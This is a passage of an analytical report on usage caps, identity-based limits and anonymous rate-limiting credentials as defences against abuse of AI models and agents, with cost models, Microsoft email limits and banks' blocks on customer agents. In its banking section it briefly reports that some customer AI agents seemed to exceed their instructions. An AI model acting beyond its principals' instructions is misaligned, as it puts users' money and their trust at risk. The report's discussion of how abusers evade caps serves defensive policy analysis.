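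Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk users are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". This weakens the case for using volume to find dangerous intruders, but the study did not compare how many requests users made. The number of techniques a user employs does not show this, since one technique can be repeated ten thousand times. The scores also measure cyber risk, so they are of little use in judging whether a cap would reduce spam.

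A cap on how long an agent may work applies more directly to orchestrated attacks. However, several operators in Anthropic's September report split their work across sessions, which hid its purpose and would also make such a cap less effective.

### What gave the operations away

Investigators usually found these operations through the text users wrote, the activity on their accounts or tips from other organisations. The next table compares some of these leads with what a simple per-account counter at the model provider would have recorded.

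| Operation | What helped to expose it | What the counter would have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | One account requesting batches of 50 posts |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from a group that investigates Russian influence | One account doing daily editorial work |
| Articles by a fictitious academic | A lead from Meta | One account writing articles and posts |
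| The French agency's news sites | Near-identical articles within three minutes, and shared web hosting | One account with a fairly high output |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Anthropic's internal investigations | Three or four batches per account |
| Alibaba's distillation | Signs that linked accounts to one organisation | About 860 exchanges per account on the peak day |

A counter might have flagged Alibaba and perhaps the French agency, along with many busy but innocent customers, but it would probably have missed the other four. Counts become more useful once investigators know which accounts belong together, because 3 million exchanges a day from one unauthorised company are much more suspicious than 860 from one account. For this reason, Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning each one separately.

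The content was often more revealing than the amount. The operator in Bangladesh named the program "fake_news_3.py". Users in other operations asked for help with staff reviews, status reports and sales pitches that described the operations. A large batch of ordinary marketing copy would have a higher count but none of these clues.

A small amount of AI use can also expose a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the content of a few AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a supposed research institute in Israel. In a sample of 36 articles on its website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. ChatGPT had written only promotional posts and replies, most of which had few views. A cap on ChatGPT use would therefore have left the website intact.

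Tips between companies matter because operators move between services and return after bans. The marketing company in the Philippines apparently tried several times to regain access to ChatGPT. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so no single provider could count all its activity. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI noticed that a banned user had returned and warned Anthropic, which then found the operation on Claude. Without that warning, Anthropic would have had no record of the earlier abuse, and the operator would have started with a new usage allowance.

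## What caps cost legitimate bulk automation: usage data and policy reversals

Most of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed would have stayed within ordinary limits, so caps would have to be much tighter to stop them. Tighter caps also interrupt more legitimate work. Microsoft announced a fairly tight cap on email in 2024 and dropped it before it took effect, after customers explained what it would break.

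### The mailbox limit that Microsoft cancelled

Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, lets each mailbox send to 10,000 recipients a day. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that only 2,000 of those could be outside the sender's organisation (*Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit*, 2024). It wanted to reduce abuse and unfair use of the service, which it had never meant for bulk mail. The limit would have applied over any 24-hour period and counted recipients again for each email, so 100 emails to the same five outside people would have used 500 of the 2,000.

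The lower limit might have made the cheapest spam unprofitable. At the Storm botnet's yield, a hijacked mailbox that lasts ten days earns about $0.79 at 10,000 emails a day and $0.16 at 2,000. If the mailbox cost as much as an average American phone verification ($0.26), the lower limit would turn the spammer's profit into a loss. Better phishing would easily have stayed profitable, since 2,000 emails bring in $280 a day at the 14 cents per email estimated for the trial with older volunteers.

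Microsoft first planned to introduce Exchange Online's Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit in January 2025. It postponed the limit to October 2025, according to Practical 365's *After March 31, 2025, Exchange Online Meters Outbound Email to External Recipients*, and then to April 2026. On 6 January 2026, Microsoft cancelled the limit indefinitely in *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). It said customers had reported serious operational problems, especially because the bulk-sending services available to them were so limited.

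Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* reports that Microsoft's usage data showed few mailboxes would exceed the limit. But some of those mailboxes sent messages that business processes depended on. One reader's organisation sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days each year, or 7,600 a day. Under the limit of 2,000 a day, one mailbox would have needed 19 days. Splitting the list among four mailboxes would have kept the mailing on schedule, but spammers can also split their lists. Another reader, in local government, described mail that residents want or need but that can look like spam.

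### The limits that stayed

Microsoft kept the limit of 10,000 recipients per mailbox. It also kept a limit on each "tenant", meaning one organisation's whole account, which it had announced in *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025). That limit depends on how many email licences the organisation has bought:

external recipients a day = 500 × (purchased licences)^0.7 + 9,500

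One licence allows 10,000 external recipients a day, and 100 licences allow about 22,000. Because the quota grows much more slowly than the number of licences, a spammer gains little by adding mailboxes to one tenant. The organisation with 38,000 renewal notices can still send them in five days.

A spammer can also open new tenants, and Microsoft tightened the rules for those in autumn 2026. Under *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a tenant gets 10% of its normal quota for its first 30 days, 25% until day 60 and all of it after that. Trial customers may email 500 outside recipients a day, down from 5,000. For schools and universities with free licences, the formula becomes

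500 × (purchased licences^0.7 + free licences^0.3) + 9,500

so free licences add much less than purchased ones. The table applies these rules to some sample customers.

| Customer | External recipients a day |
|---|---|
| Trial | 500 |
| 10 purchased licences, first 30 days | About 1,200 |
| 10 purchased licences, days 31 to 60 | About 3,000 |
| 10 purchased licences, after day 60 | About 12,000 |
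| 1,000 free education licences, none purchased | About 13,500 |
| 1,000 purchased licences | About 72,400 |

A new charity with ten licences and 5,000 members would need five days to email every member in its first month, but one day from its third month. A spammer with a new tenant would wait just as long, but loses more from the delay if Microsoft is likely to block the tenant within days.

Legitimate senders can still hit caps because of how the limits are set or counted. Microsoft allows organisations only 100 external recipients a day if they send from the default domain it gives them instead of their own. Quest's address-rewriting software sends each message out to Quest's service and back before delivery, so Exchange Online counts it as two external messages, and customers may need more licences to send the same amount.

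### When most of the people capped are innocent

Even an accurate cap can restrict more honest people than abusers if abusers are rare. Suppose a mail service has a million mailboxes and criminals control 1,000 of them. A cap stops 90% of the compromised mailboxes and 0.5% of the rest:

abusers stopped = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

honest users stopped = 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

share who are abusers = 900 ÷ (900 + 4,995) ≈ 15%

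In this invented example, an abuser is 180 times as likely as an honest user to hit the cap, but about 85% of the people who hit it have done nothing wrong. That share depends heavily on the numbers chosen.

| Assumption | Abusers stopped | Honest users stopped | Share who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Criminals control 10,000 mailboxes | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
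| The cap stops 0.05% of honest users | 900 | About 500 | 64% |
| A tighter cap stops 99% of abusers and 2% of the rest | 990 | 19,980 | 5% |

The tighter cap stops 90 more abusers and nearly 15,000 more honest users. A service would need a good reason to make that trade.

A cap can be worthwhile even when the share of abusers is low, because one compromised mailbox can do far more harm than one delayed newsletter. If each of the 900 abusers would have sent 10,000 emails a day and the cap holds them to 2,000, it prevents 7.2 million emails a day. At two seconds to delete each one, recipients save 4,000 hours. If each of the 4,995 honest users loses an hour, together they lose slightly more time than recipients save. The cap is much easier to justify if the emails are phishing, and much harder if the honest users lose a day instead of an hour. If the cap leads to a two-minute check instead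 of a block, the honest users lose only about 170 hours in total.

Heavy honest use can look suspicious to whoever checks it. In *Just confused on usage in this new plan*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, someone replying to a customer calculated that the customer had averaged a request every 90 seconds around the clock. The person replying said this was exceptional even among the top 0.1% of users and suggested automation or a shared account, both of which broke the terms. The customer said they had logged in only from home and the office and simply used the tool a lot. That rate is 960 requests a day, which one busy coding agent could make in under three hours.

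### How long ordinary agents run

A cap on how long agents may work would not affect most ordinary agent use, at least in coding. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

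So a one-hour cap would have interrupted fewer than one stretch in a thousand. Someone who starts 50 stretches a day would reach it less than once every 20 days on average. But long stretches are probably concentrated among a small group of users, who would reach it much more often.

Those users tend to be experienced. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The longest runs also grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the increase. A cap that is generous today could therefore start to restrict people as they get used to their agents, even if the models stay the same.

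These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out agents that run overnight on a schedule. Models have also improved considerably since the data was collected. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' own agents into sessions, so it could enforce a horizon cap much more easily in Claude Code than on software that others build.

The study also suggests that a volume cap should count only some kinds of action. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering. However, Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the actions and could not check what happened afterwards. A cap on sent emails would interfere with far less work than a cap on all actions, which would mostly count tasks such as editing files.

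### Limits set for cost and limits set for safety

Model providers restrict long-running agents, but often because they are expensive to run. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, in addition to limits that reset every five hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company estimated that the new limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. Some people were running Claude Code continuously, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan.

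Less than 5% of subscribers could mean up to 50,000 people in every million. If one subscriber in 1,000 were an abuser and the limits caught every one of them, abusers would make up 1,000 of those 50,000, or about 2%. VentureBeat reported that many developers thought the limits punished a lot of people for the behaviour of a few. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025) reported that some customers on the $200 plan had already lost access after a few requests, without an explanation.

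Anthropic's email to customers, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, combined two motives for the limits. It mentioned account sharing and the resale of access, which broke the rules, and constant background use, which mainly strained Anthropic's computers.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted agents more directly when it stopped letting subscriptions cover use through other companies' agent software, starting with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. Customers could still connect these agents to Claude if they paid for what they used. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying the program's popular features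 and then shutting it out. Cherny replied that the reason was "engineering constraints", according to The Indian Express's *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026).

Some legitimate users faced increases of up to 50 times their earlier monthly spending, according to The Next Web (2026). In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who used an agent for coding, reviewing documents and organising files reported costs of $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, and considered this unacceptable.

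Anthropic then planned to give subscribers a separate monthly credit for agents from 15 June. The code editor company Zed listed the amounts as $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. At the analyst's rate, the largest credit would have lasted four to eight days. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the change just before it was due. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that agents built with its developer kit still count toward the ordinary subscription limits. In October, Anthropic gave some plans monthly credits for pay-per-use access.

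The clearest way to tell a cost limit from a safety limit is to look at what removes it.

| Limit | Main stated reason | What raised or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's five-hour limits, until May 2026 | Computing capacity | A deal for more computers |
| Subscriptions no longer cover OpenClaw, April 2026 | Computing capacity | Paying for each use |
| Five-hour limit on newer accounts, October 2026 | Fraud and abuse | Verifying the account |

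Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits when it announced more capacity in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% in a promotion from May to August 2026, which suggests that the weekly limits were not meant to stop abuse. In October it removed the five-hour limit for verified customers on its $200 plan. *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that newer accounts could remain under the limit until they completed verification, a measure against fraud and abuse.

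Paying for more use solves the provider's cost problem but doesn't make the use any safer. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst, expected more limits on Exchange Online and more ways to buy out of them. Limits like that may reduce abuse by making it more expensive, but a profitable fraudster can afford the higher price more easily than a student can.

### Shops and banks that turned agents away

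In autumn 2026 several companies blocked customers' agents entirely instead of limiting how much they could do. On 20 September Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon objected that Meta had not told it about the access, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and that Muse seemed to store customers' credentials (Search Engine Journal, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Meta had said that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them (Engadget, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*).

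On 4 August, in Amazon's case against the AI search company Perplexity, an appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity's shopping agent. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under federal and Californian computer-crime laws (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). Amazon relied on its terms of use when it blocked Muse soon afterwards.

Major banks followed in October with restrictions on customers' AI agents. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab refused to let outside agents log in with a customer's password. Wells Fargo allowed agents at the customer's own risk. Schwab said it was stopping agents that tried to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week. A volume cap would not have mattered at such a low rate. The banks' main security concern was that they could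 not tell an agent from the customer, and some agents seemed to exceed their instructions. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way.

Retailers and banks also had commercial reasons to limit agents. An agent that compares prices may send its owner to another shop. Agents could also move idle savings into accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate might cost banks $47 billion a year. It is therefore hard to know how much of the inconvenience to customers was necessary for security.

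Some shops blocked shoppers' agents by accident. Maynard, of the security company Akamai, writes that agents' purchases usually failed because a shop's existing bot defences classified them as automated, not because the shop had chosen to exclude that agent. Akamai sells such defences, but its account fits how they work, because they look for signs of automation and an agent is automated even when it buys one pair of shoes for its owner.

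A cap would have been a milder measure against bulk buying. If a shop allowed five purchases per account per day, few personal agents would reach that limit, while a reseller would need another account for every five orders a day. But a cap would not have addressed the banks' worry about a single mistaken transfer. Bank of America instead requires a person to approve any payment before money leaves the account, so an agent can still prepare it.

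### People with few alternatives

Large companies can usually pay to get around a limit or negotiate an exemption. Limits are harder on organisations that send in bulk too rarely to justify a special system. One sender of 38,000 renewal notices did not want to subscribe to another product and set it up for one week's work a year.

Researchers and archivists also need to collect pages in bulk. An archivist who wants to save a million pages from a website that closes in 30 days needs about 12 days at one page per second. Under a cap of 1,000 pages a day, the archivist would save 3% of the site before it closed. A researcher under the same cap would need more than two and a half years to collect all million pages. Some sites refuse these users altogether. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's instructions to automated visitors bar 99 named agents from every page, including the one that collects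 pages for Common Crawl, a public web archive that many researchers use.

An agent may be the most practical way to shop or pay a bill for someone who cannot easily read a screen or use a mouse. They may need many more agent actions than other customers to get the same things done, so a cap on clicks or page views would affect them sooner than a cap on purchases. Blocking their agent may leave them dependent on another person. Neither Meta's launch announcement nor Bishop's report gives the number of people who shop through Muse, so outsiders cannot easily estimate how many of them this affects.

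### Moving to a registered channel

The usual reply is that people with bulk work should use a service designed for it, where the operator knows who they are and can monitor their record. Some administrators agreed with Microsoft. One commented that organisations should keep automated mail separate from personal mail, and that this was easy with Azure Communication Services, Microsoft's paid channel for software that sends messages, or another company's mailing service. Separating them also makes complaints about a mailing less likely to affect the delivery of everyone else's email.

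But the channel that Microsoft recommended starts with tight caps too. TP (2026), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, says the default is 100 emails an hour from a customer's own domain and ten from one that Microsoft manages. The next table shows how long the 38,000 renewal notices would take to send at several limits.

| Channel | Limit | Time for 38,000 notices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mailbox, current limit | 10,000 a day | 4 days |
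| Ordinary mailbox, cancelled limit | 2,000 a day | 19 days |
| Azure, own domain | 100 an hour | 16 days |
| Azure, Microsoft's domain | 10 an hour | 158 days |
| Amazon's mailing service | 200 a day | 190 days |

Without an increase, a customer who moved to Azure would have saved only three days compared with the cancelled limit. Both companies raise these limits. Amazon often does so automatically for customers who send good-quality mail, according to AWS's *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas*. Microsoft asks applicants to describe their business, the kind of email they send and the volume they expect, and advises them to reduce failed deliveries and spam complaints before applying.

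The questions are reasonable, but some customers struggled to reach the form. EventPlanner (2026), in *Increase email send limit for Email communication service*, was limited to 100 emails an hour and could not find an option to request more. Bornemisza (2024), in *How to increase Email Communication Service Quota?*, found no suitable category for a free request and was asked to pay for technical support. These are only two complaints, and people who had no trouble rarely write about it. Still, Office 365 for IT Pros also described the service as complicated for people without technical training, who were used to writing one email and choosing a mailing list.

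Other bulk channels did not fit the work. Microsoft had removed external mail from its High Volume Email service, which might otherwise have suited small senders. The local government's mailing services were reserved for messages people signed up for and could unsubscribe from, so they were unsuitable for notices a council must send. Registration did not keep abusers out either, according to one customer who complained to Microsoft that spammers were sending phishing emails through Azure.

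Batch processing is a good alternative for AI work when the tasks are independent. A researcher who wants a model to classify 100,000 documents can submit them together and wait. An agent usually has to see the result of one step before choosing the next, so it would need a new batch for every step. If each batch took an hour, a 100-step task would take more than four days.

The banks' approved channels have a similar gap. JPMorgan lets customers share their balances through companies such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, but an agent cannot use that connection to pay a bill. The start-up Cushion met the same problem in 2019, when its software logged in to customers' accounts to dispute bank fees. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* reports that one large bank urged Cushion to use an approved intermediary, but Cushion's founder feared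 that it would then be unable to dispute the fees. Schwab is now developing connections that would let agents read account information but not move money.

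## Proposals that tie caps to identity and track record

Senders who use a registered channel get a higher limit in return for information about who they are. Several proposals would similarly set AI agents' limits according to who is behind an account or how it has behaved. A few of these designs are in daily use, but most are still specifications.

### Making new accounts wait

A tiered cap gives new accounts a smaller allowance than established ones, as Microsoft now does with email. The attacker in the profit model makes 6.25 cents per message, pays $0.26 for an American account and loses it after ten days of abuse. Under a flat cap of 50 messages a day, each account brings in $31.25. If the platform allows only five messages a day during the first month, each account brings in $3.13, while an honest user gets the full 50 after 30 days.

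The attacker may respond by leaving accounts idle for a month before using them. This is worthwhile if the wait costs less than the profit it adds:

0.0625 × (50 − 5) × 10 = $28.13 per account

Waiting for accounts to age costs far less than that. Even if the platform found and closed 5% of idle accounts every day, about 21% would still be open after a month, and each of those would cost the attacker around $1.21. A tier based only on age stops people who need accounts immediately, but someone who keeps a stock of old accounts can mostly ignore it.

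A complaint record is harder to acquire by waiting. Suppose an account moves up after 500 messages if no more than one recipient has complained. A spammer who annoys one recipient in 100 would pass about 4% of the time, and an honest sender who annoys one in 1,000 would pass about 91% of the time. But the platform must let the account send 500 messages before judging it, and those would earn this attacker $31.25, compared with less than half a cent at the Storm botnet's yield. Complaint-based tiers therefore look strong against cheap spam and much weaker against good phishing, unless the platform also makes accounts expensive to obtain.

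### Business texts in the United States

Business text messages in the United States are already subject to tiered caps under a registration system called 10DLC. The name is short for "ten-digit long code", an ordinary local phone number that a company uses to send texts by software. The company registers its legal name and tax number, then describes each "campaign": what the texts are for, what they look like and how recipients agreed to get them. A vetting firm can give the company a score out of 100, which the mobile carriers use to set its limits. These were the usual tiers in 2025, counted in message segments because carriers split long texts.

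| Vetting score | T-Mobile, per company per day | AT&T, per campaign per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 75 to 100 | 200,000 | 4,500 |
| 50 to 74 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| 25 to 49 | 10,000 | 240 |
| 1 to 24 | 2,000 | 240 |

T-Mobile counts messages by company, so a sender can increase its allowance by registering a second company but not by buying more phone numbers. Registration and vetting cost less than $100, which a sender earning 6.25 cents per message would recover within a day even on T-Mobile's lowest tier. The bigger obstacle is probably that the sender needs a company with a tax number and an explanation that satisfies a reviewer. Texts also cost about a cent each to send, more than a thousand times what a Storm email earned, so spam that earned as little as Storm's would lose money even without a cap.

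There is little public evidence on whether 10DLC has reduced spam. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, about five times the 2020 figure, although the number of reports had fallen. The system may still have worked on the traffic it covers. Fraudsters can avoid business registration by sending texts from racks of ordinary SIM cards or using internet messaging services. The losses alone don't show how much abuse registration prevented and how much it moved elsewhere.

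### Agents that identify themselves

Websites have no equivalent register for agents, and many block them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore et al., 2026) proposes limiting agents by default and blocking only malicious behaviour. It argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. The agent could read any page that is open to people without an account, and it would inherit the person's subscriptions.

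An agent would declare with each request which system it is, whom it represents and what it wants the page for, such as personal use or training an AI model. The site would publish its terms in a file called agents.txt. In an example from Bandara and colleagues, a personal agent may read up to 100,000 tokens a day without logging in, a subscriber's agent has no limit, and a company collecting training data needs a licence.

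At 2,000 tokens a page, the free allowance comes to 50 pages a day, which is enough for most readers but too few for an archivist. The allowance would do little against spam, because it limits what an agent reads rather than what it posts. The bigger weakness is that the free tier requires no login, so unless the site can recognise returning visitors some other way, an operator can present each new agent as belonging to a different person.

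Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on honest declarations and that bad actors will falsify them. They would have agents sign their declarations, and suggest that sites also watch for behaviour that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as an agent that declares personal use but reads at an industrial rate. They note that this monitoring doesn't yet exist at the scale of the web and would raise privacy problems. The framework is a proposal and has not been trialled.

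Work on signing agents' traffic has advanced further. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key, its software signs every request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. An impostor who copies the agent's name still cannot produce its signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, finished a general method for signing web requests in 2024, and in 2025 it set up a group to adapt the method for bots. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests that year. Cloudflare presents signatures as a tool for operators who want sites to recognise their crawlers.

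A signature identifies the agent company but not the customer. If a site allows 10,000 requests a day from a company with a million users, one spammer can use up everybody's share. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the same problem with blocking, since cutting off an agent company because of one attacker also cuts off its legitimate users. Cloudflare rejects the obvious fix of also signing for each user, because websites could then track individuals across the web.

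Under *OpenPort Protocol*, the business whose software the agent wants to use issues the credential itself instead of relying on declarations. It checks each request in a fixed order: whether the credential is valid, whether the request comes from a permitted network, whether it is within the limit for that credential and address, and whether the agent may do what it asks. Someone exploring with a stolen credential therefore uses up the allowance even on requests that fail the last check. The specification assumes that credentials will leak, and requires that revoking one takes effect immediately.

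By default, OpenPort also turns an agent's changes into drafts that a person must approve. At five seconds each, approving 10,000 emails would take almost 14 hours. A business can switch on automatic execution for a limited time, so that its own invoices don't have to wait for approval. These controls protect a business from agents it has chosen to admit. They don't establish whether two credentials belong to the same person, which a public platform would need to know. OpenPort has a working reference version with automated security and abuse tests, which check that the software follows the rules but are not a field trial.

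### How to prove a quota without giving a name

Cryptographers have a way to limit each user without identifying anyone. The simplest version uses single-use tokens, and Privacy Pass, an existing IETF standard, works this way:

1. The user's software picks a long random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. An issuer, which knows the user and has checked that they have some quota left, signs the disguised number.
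3. The software removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but the issuer has never seen the number underneath.
4. The user gives a website the number and its signature. The site checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used that number before, and lets the request through.

If the issuer signs 100 tokens per user per hour, each user can make 100 requests an hour, and neither the issuer nor the site can tell whose requests they are. Apple has issued similar tokens to people with genuine Apple devices since 2022. But every request needs its own signature, and a site cannot cancel the remaining tokens of someone who misbehaves.

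*Anonymous rate-limited credentials*, or ARC, replace the many tokens with one credential that works a fixed number of times. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies the scheme. At issuance, the user's software chooses a secret number *m*, encrypts it and sends it to the server. The server returns a credential tied to *m* without learning *m*.

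For each use, the software picks a serial number *i* that it has not used before, from 0 up to one less than the limit. It then computes a tag:

tag = (m + i)⁻¹ × T

Here *T* is a value that anyone can calculate from public information, such as the site's name and the date. The software sends the tag with a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows that the credential is genuine and that *i* is within the limit, without revealing *m* or *i*. The server accepts the request if the proof is valid and the tag is new.

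A small example shows how this exposes reuse. Suppose the secret is 3, the limit is four, and arithmetic wraps around at 11, as a clock's does at 12. The inverse of a number is what you multiply it by to get 1. The inverse of 3 is therefore 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which wraps around to 1.

| Use | Serial number | m + i | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 4 × T |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 3 × T |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 9 × T |
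| Fourth | 3 | 6 | 2 × T |
| Fifth | 0 again | 3 | 4 × T, which the server has already seen |

A fifth use has to repeat a serial number and therefore a tag. The server learns that the same credential produced both requests, but still not whose it is. The first four tags look unrelated. (In practice the numbers have more than 70 digits, so nobody can find the secret by trying them all.)

In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue one ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 single-use tokens of the faster kind. Checking each use took longer with ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds compared with 0.057 for a token. Over all 1,000 uses, ARC would take the server about 741 milliseconds and the tokens 156. Either is fast enough for most websites, though Cloudflare tested a version of ARC that did not yet include the proof about the serial number.

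Under ARC, an abuser can still use the whole allowance. *Anonymous credit tokens*, or ACT, address this by storing a hidden balance in the credential. The user proves that the balance is high enough, and the server returns a new credential with a lower one. The server can deduct more for a suspicious request, or end the user's access by returning no credential. The user must wait for the new credential before making another request, so ACT also caps concurrent requests. Schlesinger gives these as reasons to prefer ACT to ARC in the IETF slides *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, and reports that Cloudflare and Google were exploring its use to limit AI agents. Cloudflare has published a small demonstration in which an agent gets three requests to a pizzeria's menu.

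On 22 July 2026 the IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC, according to the public record of the draft by Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026), *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. The group had not found an attractive version whose privacy would survive quantum computers. With ARC, someone could record requests now and later use a quantum computer to work out which came from the same person. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains that a quantum computer could forge the older signed tokens but could not link past ones to their owners, because the disguise hides the number perfectly.

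The decision also affects designs built on ARC. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an April draft, used ARC to limit individual agents within one company's traffic, though it allowed for other methods. ACT was still a proposal by two individuals in February, when Schlesinger and Meunier last updated *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026).

### One credential per person

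All these schemes limit the use of a credential, but somebody still has to limit how many credentials each person gets. Cloudflare suggests that the company running the agent could do this by giving each logged-in user a quota, since other parties would stop trusting a company that set its quotas too high. This would again limit accounts rather than people, so the operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts would have received 29 quotas.

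*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. When the person joins a service, their device derives a pseudonym that stays the same on that service and is different on every other. The service can count that person's messages, record complaints against them and refuse them a second account after a ban. Services cannot link a person's pseudonyms, even if they work together or with the issuer.

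This would add the per-person cap that the profit model lacked, so to send a million messages the attacker would need 2,000 people's credentials instead of 2,000 phone codes.

Parts of the 2024 proposal now exist. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans irises to give each person a single anonymous ID, and has enrolled more than ten million people. Regulators in several countries have restricted it, and Brazil barred it from paying people for their scans. European Union law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet that supports pseudonyms by the end of 2026. Whether the wallet limits each person to one account depends on how each service uses it.

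Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a project that Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify, is meant to avoid relying on any one kind of identity. Mozilla (2026) explains that a limit works only if it is tied to something an attacker cannot cheaply obtain in bulk. A paid subscription or a long-standing account would do, so users would not need a passport or an expensive phone.

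In PACT, a site that knows a user well, called an Anchor, gives the user's browser an anonymous endorsement. When the user visits another site, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential from that site's Moderator, the party that manages its limits. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one. It can then raise the visitor's allowance after good behaviour or lower it after bad, so PACT allows tiered caps without identifying the visitor. An AI agent could carry its user's credential, or the company running the agent could act as an Anchor.

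Mozilla acknowledges that hiding the Anchor forces the Moderator to give every newcomer the same starting allowance. The Moderator must therefore set that allowance for the weakest Anchor it accepts. If one Anchor requires a $10 subscription and another a $0.26 phone code, an attacker will use the phone code.

PACT is still at the design stage. IETF's *MoLE Protocols* (2026), a July draft, specifies ways to prove an endorsement without revealing who issued it. The IETF has opened a non-working-group mailing list on the subject. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants in a May workshop gave the highest priority to sparing users repeated checks. That would help honest people even if PACT did little to stop determined abusers.

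### Sold identities and people without one

A person can sell or rent out a credential that proves they are real. Romance fraudsters often pay $70 to $100 for a profile with a bought identity. At that price, the attacker from the profit model would lose money, because each credential would earn only $31.25 on one platform. rud.is (2026) predicts a similar trade around PACT, in which people farm tokens from whichever sites issue them.

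To limit the sale of credentials, issuers can make them expire and require the original person to renew them. People who sell their credentials also risk a lasting ban from services they may want to use, though this won't deter those who have no interest in those services. Renting may be especially hard to detect with AI agents. If users may lend their credential to an agent, a site cannot easily tell whether the agent is the person's own assistant or belongs to a stranger who is renting the credential. A cap still limits how much the renter can do with each person's credential.

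Stricter proof of identity excludes more people. The World Bank estimates that at least 800 million people have no official identity document. Others have good reasons not to show theirs, and some cannot use an iris scanner or a recent phone. Mozilla proposes accepting many kinds of Anchor and letting people without any endorsement fall back on existing checks, such as creating an account or solving a CAPTCHA. But it also observes that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. If the fallback gives a useful allowance, attackers will exploit it, and if it doesn't, people without endorsements will get worse service. A small allowance that grows with good behaviour seems the best compromise, although it makes honest newcomers wait.

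Issuers would also gain power over who can take part online. A government that issues the only accepted credential could withhold it from a dissident, and a company could favour its own customers. Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers, which limits this power but may let each person hold several credentials. A person with credentials from five issuers could then send 250 messages a day under a cap of 50 per credential.

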